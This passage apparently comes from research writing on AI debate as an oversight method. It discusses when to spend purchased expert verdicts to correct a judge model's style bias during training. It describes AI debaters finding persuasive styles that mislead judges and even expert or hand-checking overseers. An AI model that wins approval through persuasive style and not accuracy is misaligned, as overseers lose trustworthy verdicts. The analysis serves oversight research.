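Fresh verdicts are most valuable early in training, since much of the bias in Zhang and colleagues' online run appeared in the first third. A developer who buys 3,000 expert verdicts for $75,000 might use half of them in the first third of the run and concentrate on debates where the style has changed most.

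These verdicts can correct only the difference between the judge model and the experts. If the model's b has drifted to 0.8 and the experts' is 0.5, retraining can bring the model's b back towards 0.5. But if the debaters have found a style that also convinces the experts, fresh verdicts will reinforce it. Wen and colleagues similarly point out that developers who check a few outputs by hand can be misled too. To lower the experts' own b, a developer has to change what the experts see or how long they have, for example by giving them the disputed claims before the speeches. More careful reading takes more time, so each verdict costs more.
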